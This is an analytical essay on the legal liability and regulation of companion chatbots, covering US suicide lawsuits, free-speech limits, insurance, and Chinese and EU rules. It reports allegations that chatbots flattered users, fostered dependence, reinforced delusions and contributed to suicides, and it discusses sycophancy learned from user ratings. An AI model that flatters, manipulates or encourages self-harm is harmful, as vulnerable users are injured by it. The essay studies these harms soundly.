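The main objection to strict liability is that an operator pays for the harm its chatbot does but earns nothing for most of the good. Suppose a chatbot talks 20 people out of suicide and contributes to five deaths. A strictly liable operator could save money by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, although 15 more people would die. A court applying negligence law can take the 20 people saved into account. Strict liability therefore makes more sense for replies that help nobody, such as encouraging self-harm, than for difficult judgements about how to comfort someone.

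A 2025 California law bars companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused harm autonomously (Aesop Academy, 2026). They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

### What courts have decided so far

Courts have decided very little about chatbots, and most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, which contain one side's allegations.

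| Case | Main allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A companion chatbot was responsible for a 14-year-old's suicide | Settlement agreed in January 2026, with no finding of fault |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Pending in San Francisco |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, No. 5431 | ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts | Pending; includes Raine |
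| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Similar to the eight states' claims | Filed in June 2026; no ruling on fault |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and harmed children | Filed on October 14, 2026; no ruling on fault |

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in Florida after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let every claim proceed except intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the claimant could win, as The Dispatch explains, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the death. Character Technologies and Google later agreed in principle to settle this and other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms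 were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

The ruling also matters to developers that supply models to other companies. Judge Conway let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it allegedly took a substantial part in building its models into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app or any part of it. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer that helps design an operator's chatbot could share the liability, while one that only rents out a finished model would have a better defence.

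Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that the company's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them. OpenAI published its post about safeguards weakening in long conversations on the day of the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

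Early in 2026, a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, coordinated this case with others against OpenAI. There are 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and 12 according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, but it does not decide who is right. Five of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination involve deaths, and three of the dead were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Adam's Law would not have covered those three.

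Newer suits may join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the allegation is true, a filter would have had trouble catching these conversations, because most teenagers can discuss Greek ethics safely.

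Eight states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. With Florida's suit, nine state courts are considering similar claims and could rule differently.

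OpenAI says that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers, who use it on average for under 15 minutes a day, mostly for learning or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Those figures are a fair reply to the claim that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but an average reveals little about the few who confide in it for hours.

Other suits concern violence by users. In April 2026, families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI negligently failed to report the shooter and that ChatGPT was defective, according to Michigan Public (2026). British Columbia has also sued. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT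 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence looks harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed and banned the shooter's account months before the shooting.

### Is a chatbot a product, and does Section 230 protect it?

Strict liability for defects applies to products and generally not to services. OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Character.AI similarly argued in Garcia that software is not a tangible good, but the judge rejected its motion to dismiss, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case settled before anyone tested that distinction at trial, and other courts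 do not have to follow her ruling. Mondaq considers the question still open.

A missing age check is plainly part of a chatbot's design, but flattery is harder to classify as design or expression. A compliment is expression, yet a habit of giving compliments comes from training, which is a design choice.

In the litigation over social media addiction, a California judge held that platforms are not products under product liability law, but let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If courts treat chatbots the same way, families could still recover damages, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

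Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provides. A forum's owner is therefore usually not liable for what its members post. Several claimants argue that the law does not protect OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own replies. This seems right for most conversations, since no other person wrote the sentences. The answer is less clear when a chatbot quotes a website or when a user wrote the instructions for a Character.AI persona, although even then the company's model writes the replies.

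The Garcia ruling did not decide whether Section 230 applies, and National Law Review still listed the question as open in May. KQED reported on December 1 that the families in San Francisco were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible. Companies can also raise the First Amendment as a defence.

### How can a family prove that a chatbot caused a death?

Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Because there is little general evidence on chatbots and suicide, families who sue have to rely mainly on the facts of their own case, and better statistics might not help them much.

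Suppose that ten in 100,000 people in some vulnerable group would die by suicide each year without a chatbot, and 15 do so with one. The chatbot then causes a third of the deaths. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the chance that it caused any particular death is 33%, so every family loses if it must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death. If 25 died with the chatbot, the chance would be 60% and every family would win, including the 40% whose relative would have died anyway. A court could instead award each family a share of its damages equal to the probability, which would make the company pay roughly the right total, but American courts rarely do this.

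Chat records can provide stronger evidence than statistics. The link between the chatbot and the harm is fairly clear if the sleepless driver wrote that he was going to bed and the chatbot talked him into leaving, but not if he had already started the engine. The company holds these records, so a duty to preserve them after a serious complaint would help both honest claimants and honest companies.

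### Private suits and state penalties

Statutes can avoid some of these difficulties by penalizing violations even when no one can prove an injury. California and New York differ on who can seek the penalties.

| | SB 243 | June 2026 draft of Adam's Law | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents | Attorney general |
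| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families: actual and punitive damages | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Other remedies | Court orders, legal fees | Court orders, legal fees | May include destruction of algorithms |

The draft's terms come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed version of Adam's Law lets private parties sue only over certain violations.

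Under the draft, a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million, and an intentional one up to $150 million. In New York, the total depends on how courts count violations. If each forbidden reply counted as a violation, one a day could cost an operator up to $9.1 million a year. OpenAI could pay that easily, but a small company could not. Courts should therefore consider the failure rate when they set a penalty.

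Private suits don't depend on an attorney general's budget or politics, and they can force a company to hand over internal documents, including its launch records. But settlements often keep those documents from the public, and lawyers have little reason to take a case in which a chatbot's flattery ended a friendship. State officials can act on many small harms at once. Coordinated state suits can also lead to large settlements, such as Meta's $18 billion settlement over child safety in August 2026.

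The two kinds of enforcement can reinforce each other. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence or as evidence of it, and four of the eight cases in the San Francisco motion use this theory. But obeying the law is not a complete defence. The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* adds to operators' duties under other laws, so an operator could follow its suicide protocol exactly and still be negligent.

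An order to destroy an algorithm is the harshest remedy. It makes sense when a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, or when no less drastic remedy works. But it would also end useful conversations and take a companion away from users who depend on it. If an operator only rents its model, the order could cover the operator's instructions and other additions, but not the developer's model unless the developer was also liable.

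### Insurance and companies that cannot pay

Insurance could let chatbot operators pay a yearly premium instead of facing an uncertain court judgment. An insurer might charge less to an operator that tests its chatbot in long conversations, which would give operators a reason to improve safety before anyone is hurt. But chatbot failures are hard to insure because the same failure can occur in many conversations at once.

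An insurer might cover 1,000 small operators, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If they all rent the same model, one bad update could bring 1,000 claims, worth $10 billion, in one year out of 100 and none in the other 99. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers would probably cap such policies or exclude AI from them.

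A company without insurance may also have too little to lose. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only the $50 million it has, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. It will not spend $2 million to remove the danger, even though that would prevent $10 million in expected harm in the first year.

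A chatbot company can run out of money while it still faces claims. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its filings cited potential litigation costs and dealings with regulators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company also spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August and was losing $8 to $9 million a month. It might well have failed even without the lawsuits.

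Character.ai proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The winning bidder for the app offered over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence and other assets. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

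If the court approves the sale, the new owner could run the same app without most of its old liabilities, though it would be liable for new harm. People with existing claims would have to collect mainly from the sale proceeds. Secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid first, so injured users may receive only part of what they are owed. Bot Mutiny found that the early filings did not address how the lawsuits would be treated. States can usually continue enforcement suits during a bankruptcy, but they too must collect any penalty through the bankruptcy court.

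Legislators could require operators to carry insurance or post a bond that grows with their number of users. This would protect victims better than a higher penalty, which a company with no money cannot pay. Where insurers refuse cover, a levy on operators could finance a compensation fund. The United States has such a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A chatbot fund would still need rules for deciding which injuries a chatbot caused. The levy should also be higher for chatbots with higher failure rates, so that careful operators do not subsidize careless ones.

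## What limits do free speech and federal law place on American rules?

A court could strike down any of the rules described so far if a state passed it. The First Amendment bars Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech, and chatbots mostly talk. Congress can also override state laws. It has not done so for chatbots, but Levy reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

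### Whose speech is a chatbot's reply?

A language model probably has no rights of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts ChatGPT in the same class as a toaster. But he adds that "restrictions on the speech of AI might violate the rights of human beings". Those human beings could be the people who run the company, or the users, who have a right to receive information and ideas.

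The leading precedent for the company's claim is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A company could argue that it also makes expressive choices when it writes rules for how its chatbot talks.

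Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but doubted that the principle covers every algorithm. If people decide which posts to exclude and software carries out their decision, the choice is still theirs. The answer might differ if an algorithm simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or if a language model decides what counts as hateful.

A chatbot designed for engagement resembles the algorithm Barrett described, which shows people what they like. The company's free speech claim is therefore strongest for behaviour it chose, such as declining to take sides on abortion, and weakest for flattery the model learned from users' ratings. A company that tells a jury it never meant its chatbot to flatter people will also have trouble arguing in another court that the flattery was its message.

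The users' claim doesn't depend on what the company meant. The Committee quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, who write that AI programs "have no self to express". But their article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), leans towards protecting the output, largely because users have a right to read it. The Committee replies that courts might not extend children's right to information to text that a machine generates to keep them engaged.

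Courts have only begun to consider these arguments. The judge in the Garcia case let the suit proceed despite Character.AI's free speech defence, and the parties then settled. In October 2026 a widow suing over the Florida State University shooting told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

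### Does a ban on flattery regulate speech or a product?

An official has to judge what a reply means to decide whether it breaks a ban on flattery, which suggests that the ban regulates content. Under New York's 2026 law, a chatbot may tell a girl that her poem is weak but not that it is stunning. A rule that allows criticism and forbids praise arguably favours one viewpoint, and courts are especially hostile to such rules. The law's ban on personal opinions is no easier to defend. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what AI may write.

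Defenders of such laws reply that the laws regulate how a product works. A company decides whether to train on users' ratings, store old conversations and send notifications, and a rule on any of these applies regardless of what the chatbot writes. The state's purpose matters too. Texas told the Supreme Court that it wanted a different balance of views on social media, and the justices held that this was not a valid reason to interfere with speech. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* points out that the ruling leaves room for laws with other aims, such as competition or consumer choice.

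The Committee also argues that California's bill mostly covers "abhorrent content" that an adult could be held liable for saying to a child. That is a good defence of a ban on encouraging self-harm, but it doesn't work for flattery, because no law stops an adult from flattering a child.

The product argument is therefore much stronger for rules on memory, notifications and training rewards than for rules on particular words. A law aimed at sycophancy would be safer from legal challenge if it regulated what companies reward in training, although companies might call those rewards an editorial choice too.

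### How closely will courts examine these rules?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) describes three levels of scrutiny, which determine how good a reason the state must give for its law.

| Level | When it applies | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets protected speech because of its content | Serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way |
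| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens protected speech only incidentally | Advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law restricts only unprotected speech, such as obscenity | Have a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |

States nearly always lose under strict scrutiny and usually win under rational basis, so the choice of level often decides the case.

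Courts often apply a more lenient test when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product to customers. The facts must be uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unduly burdensome. A required notice that a chatbot is not human should pass this test easily. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 state companion chatbot laws, all of which require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

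Warnings about harm are riskier for the state. SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which is partly a judgement, though a cautious one. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued New York in November 2026 over mental health warnings on social media (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A similar measure in Colorado is already on hold (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Shi and colleagues proposed a notice that chatbots reduce people's wish to confide in others, which would invite the same challenge because the evidence for it comes mainly from one trial.

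**A ban on sycophancy towards minors** would probably face strict scrutiny, since children have free speech rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California's studies showed mostly correlations and small effects, and the Court ruled that such uncertain evidence could not justify the ban.

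The evidence on flattery is stronger, because Cheng and colleagues ran randomised experiments. But their participants were adults, and the harm measured was that they became less willing to make peace after a quarrel. A court would also ask why a milder rule, such as letting parents choose a blunter chatbot, would not be enough. New York's ban on all flattery could well fail. Adam's Law has a better chance because it requires only reasonable measures against disproportionate praise. A good experiment with teenagers could help defend both laws, or show that the ban is unnecessary.

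In *Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires a website to check visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid such a check. Because a state may keep this material from children, the burden on adults is incidental and the law only had to pass intermediate scrutiny.

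That reasoning fits a chatbot's sexual role-play well but New York's law less well, because the law also makes operators check adults' ages before a chatbot may give them an opinion or recall what they wrote yesterday. A state has no settled power to keep those features from children. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, stresses that the decision is narrow.

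Lower courts may read it more broadly. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Ohio's law restricting minors on social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, see this as a sign that age checks are spreading far beyond pornography. New York can also argue that its age check is a light burden, since adults who refuse it can still use a chatbot without the listed features. Age checks for sexual content will probably survive in court, but it is hard to predict whether checks for ordinary conversation will.

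### Have companies challenged the chatbot laws?

News searches in early December 2026 found no suit against SB 243, Adam's Law or New York's 2026 law, though they could have missed a recent filing. NetChoice has concentrated on social media. Besides the suit over New York's warnings, it has challenged California's warning labels (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

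After *Moody*, it is hard for a company to challenge a whole law, because it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. New York could defend its law by pointing to the ban on encouraging a child's suicide, which few judges would want to block. A tutoring company would have an easier case if it challenged only the ban on opinions, as applied to its history lessons.

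Waiting too long to sue can also defeat a company's request to suspend a law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI filed on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor signed it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court refused to suspend the law, mainly because of the delay, and did not assess whether xAI's free speech argument was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed. A company that wants to stop New York's law before January 1 has little time left to sue.

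### Can the federal government override state laws?

Congress can replace state AI laws with a national rule, but its attempts have failed so far. The president can't do so alone. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* reports that Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, arguing that a "patchwork" of state rules impedes innovation. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

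The order instead puts pressure on states. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to a memo quoted by Broadband Breakfast (2026). It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and presidential advisers to draft a national law for Congress that would not override states' child safety protections. That exception does not bind the task force, but it suggests that laws like SB 243 are not the administration's main target.

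The task force's early work fits this. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by xAI against a Colorado AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) quotes officials who objected to the law's rules on diversity, not to any rule on companion chatbots. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction. A suit can therefore delay a state's rules even before a court decides it.

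The federal government could also argue that a state law burdens commerce between states too heavily. That argument looks hard to win against chatbot laws that apply only to users in the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farmers affected were outside the state.

### What would the bills in Congress change?

As introduced, the GUARD Act would bar AI companions for minors and penalise companies whose chatbots encourage minors to commit suicide, self-harm or "imminent physical or sexual violence", in the words of Crowell & Moring's *Federal and State Regulators Target AI Chatbots and Intimate Imagery*. The penalties would be easier to defend than the ban, because the ban would also keep harmless conversations from children.

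Three other proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Their effect on everyday chatbots would be mostly indirect:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require a test for sycophancy.
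- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This could delay a new version of ChatGPT, but probably not a companion app that runs on an older model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It might help a cyclist injured by a driver whom a chatbot had encouraged, if a court counted the encouragement as an action, but not the driver himself.

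### The White House accord

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

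The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published some after meeting the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

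These audits could begin two years before California's, but they have no completion date. The published commitments don't mention flattery, dependence or children. The makers of Replika and Character.AI did not sign, so the accord does not cover the best-known companion apps. It may still be useful if the auditors examine how OpenAI, Google and Meta choose between versions of their chatbots.

### What each side wants

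State officials can point out that Congress has passed no chatbot law, so striking down the state laws would leave no chatbot law to protect children. The 12 state laws also have much in common, since all require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and a disclosure that the chatbot is an AI.

Technology companies answer that the differences between state laws cost them money. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harms, as California's vetoed AB 1064 would have done. Most states instead require reasonable measures. An operator can switch off notifications in one state fairly cheaply, but a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state's definition of flattery. This is a good argument for common standards, but it doesn't justify having no standards at all.

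The industry is divided. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft of Adam's Law as too prescriptive, while OpenAI supported the bill and, according to Lecher, praised it for keeping useful tools available to teenagers. Companies also try to shape the laws they accept. McQue (2026) reported in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that they seek wording that exempts some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would exclude the chatbots that most people use.

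Child-safety groups mostly want states to go further. Levy reports that Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, thinks no state has a stronger law on children and AI than New York. Two other groups asked California to adopt parts of New York's bill. Their best point is that a child cannot be expected to recognise a simulated friendship as a sales technique, so the company should be responsible for avoiding such friendships.

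Civil-liberties groups worry about how future governments will use these powers. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the Supreme Court for treating burdens on speech more leniently than bans. The risk of misuse is greatest with New York's ban on opinions, because if one state may forbid a chatbot to give a 17-year-old any opinion, another may try to forbid only the opinions its governor dislikes on abortion or immigration.

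## How do China, the European Union, Britain and Australia regulate chatbots?

China already has the sort of rule that civil-liberties groups fear. A single article forbids companion chatbots to flatter users into dependence or to promote ideas hostile to the socialist system. The European Union bans manipulation by any AI system but makes the manipulation hard to prove. Britain and Australia mostly regulate harmful content and children's access to it.

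### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), published draft rules on human-like AI services on December 27, 2025. It issued the final Measures with four other agencies on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, shows how much the rules changed from the draft.

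| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any emotional interaction with a human-like AI | Only sustained emotional interaction |
| User says they will attempt suicide | A person takes over the conversation, and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes with help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Two hours of continuous use | Reminder to stop for a while | Reminder to watch the time, repeated every two hours |
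| Training on users' chats | Needs each user's separate consent | Needs separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | Not banned |

The regulator did not say why it dropped the requirement for a human to take over the conversation, but the number of staff needed may be the reason. At the weekly rate of suicidal intent that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a service with 345 million users would need staff to take over for about half a million people a week. Companies must still contact someone, even when the user is an adult, and adults must name an emergency contact if the company needs one. When a user clearly shows that their life is in danger, a Chinese company cannot simply offer a crisis line, as an operator in California can. A false alarm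 may therefore reveal something to the emergency contact that the user never meant to share.

The Measures go further on dependence than any American state law. Companies may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their minds or get them addicted. If a user seems overly dependent, a pop-up must remind them that an AI wrote the replies. The two-hour reminder is for everyone, although Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes it as a measure for users who seem over-reliant. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must stop promptly and may not hold them back by continuing the conversation. This rule would cover every tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell study, including the hint that New York's law may miss.

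The ban on flattery is less clear. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes it as covering indulging users too much, making them dependent or addicted, "and" harming their relationships with other people. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or" instead of "and". If a regulator must show all three, it has to prove that the chatbot harmed the user's relationships, but if any one is enough, a single fawning reply could break the rule.

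Companies also don't know exactly which products the Measures cover. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and education are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, but many people use general assistants that way. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the definitions and call for separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also want the rules to consider users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. That seems right, since a 30-year-old prone to psychosis may be at greater risk than a healthy 70-year-old.

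### What China's safety assessment can find

A company must assess a service's safety and send a report to the provincial regulator when it launches the service, adds related functions or makes major changes with new technology. It must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a company has done this before listing its app. The regulator reviews reports in writing each year and can inspect the company.

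The Measures do not make a company wait for the regulator to approve its report, although people often describe this as prior approval. They also set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test conversations. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment does not score emotional dependence separately. The assessment does cover crisis handling, complaints, and users' ages and usage time, from which a regulator might infer some dependence.

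The assessment at 100,000 monthly users may be more useful than the one at launch. If each user has 20 conversations a month, the company will have two million to examine, including about 20 with a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. A launch test of 10,000 conversations would probably have missed that failure. The Measures also require companies to keep monitoring the service, correct systematic errors and restrict or suspend it if they find a serious risk. But companies don't have to report how many failures they found.

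A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it harmed someone's life or health. The regulator can also order the company to stop the service, which is a far greater threat to a large company than these small fines.

### Enforcement and its cost to users

Chinese regulators began acting before the Measures took effect. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned the operator of the companion app Zhumengdao over sexual content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reports. In May 2026, a district regulator in Hangzhou said it had pressed the operator of another app, EchoMe, to withdraw it from app stores and fix its faults, according to *拟人化互动服务之变* (冯, 2026). The same article quotes a commentator who said 14,000 AI personas had been removed in Shanghai, but it mentions no fine under the new Measures.

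The largest companies removed chatbot personas without waiting for an order. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on June 30, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on July 15. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by 冯, says the companies feared that users' own personas might turn into companions without anyone noticing, so it was safer to close the whole feature. Zhang also says nobody has set a measurable threshold for what counts as inducing addiction or for when to step in if a user is upset.

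That caution distressed some users. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Some users tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app Maoxiang, where the personas continue. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that the app "may" require age verification. Its mode for minors offers just four characters, all teachers or tutors, but a child can avoid this mode by registering with an adult's identity number, as children did to evade China's gaming limits.

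The rules moved some users from big platforms to companion apps, and at least one of those apps was still breaking the rules. After July 15, reporters found that the app 喵呜小手机 had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. A regulator that wants to protect dependent users should check where they go when a large service closes.

The concern behind the Measures is reasonable. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% of whom said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. The survey doesn't show that chatbots caused this. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer interviewed by Fu, suspects, like many Chinese people, that the government also wants to encourage births as the population falls. Nothing in the text of the Measures confirms or rules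 out that motive.

China's rules plainly endanger free speech. Companion chatbots may not incite people to overthrow the socialist system, violate "socialist core values", spread rumours or promote "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for histories that challenge its own. Their training data must also fit socialist core values. A companion that accurately described what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably break the rules. People tell companions things they would not post online, and companies must keep logs and cooperate with inspections. Companies may not share chats with third parties, except where other laws provide for it. A duty to detect a user's despair therefore gives the state a reason to have companies watch private conversations.

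### The European Union's bans on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act, both in force since February 2, 2025, could apply to engagement-driven chatbots. They cover companies that sell, operate or use an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to show that:

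- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The man with the restaurant plan shows how hard this is. Losing his pension would surely be significant harm. But he might have quit his job without the chatbot's praise, and the chatbot's maker would say that encouragement is not a manipulative technique. The word "purposefully" also seems to exclude flattery that the model learned by accident. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a broader view, stating that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, for instance because human feedback rewards them, even if nobody at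 the company intended it. But the guidelines don't bind courts.

A regulator would do better to look at many users together, since the ban also covers effects on groups. If the company's launch records showed that one version of a chatbot led more live users to make a harmful decision than another version did, the regulator would not have to establish what any one person would have done.

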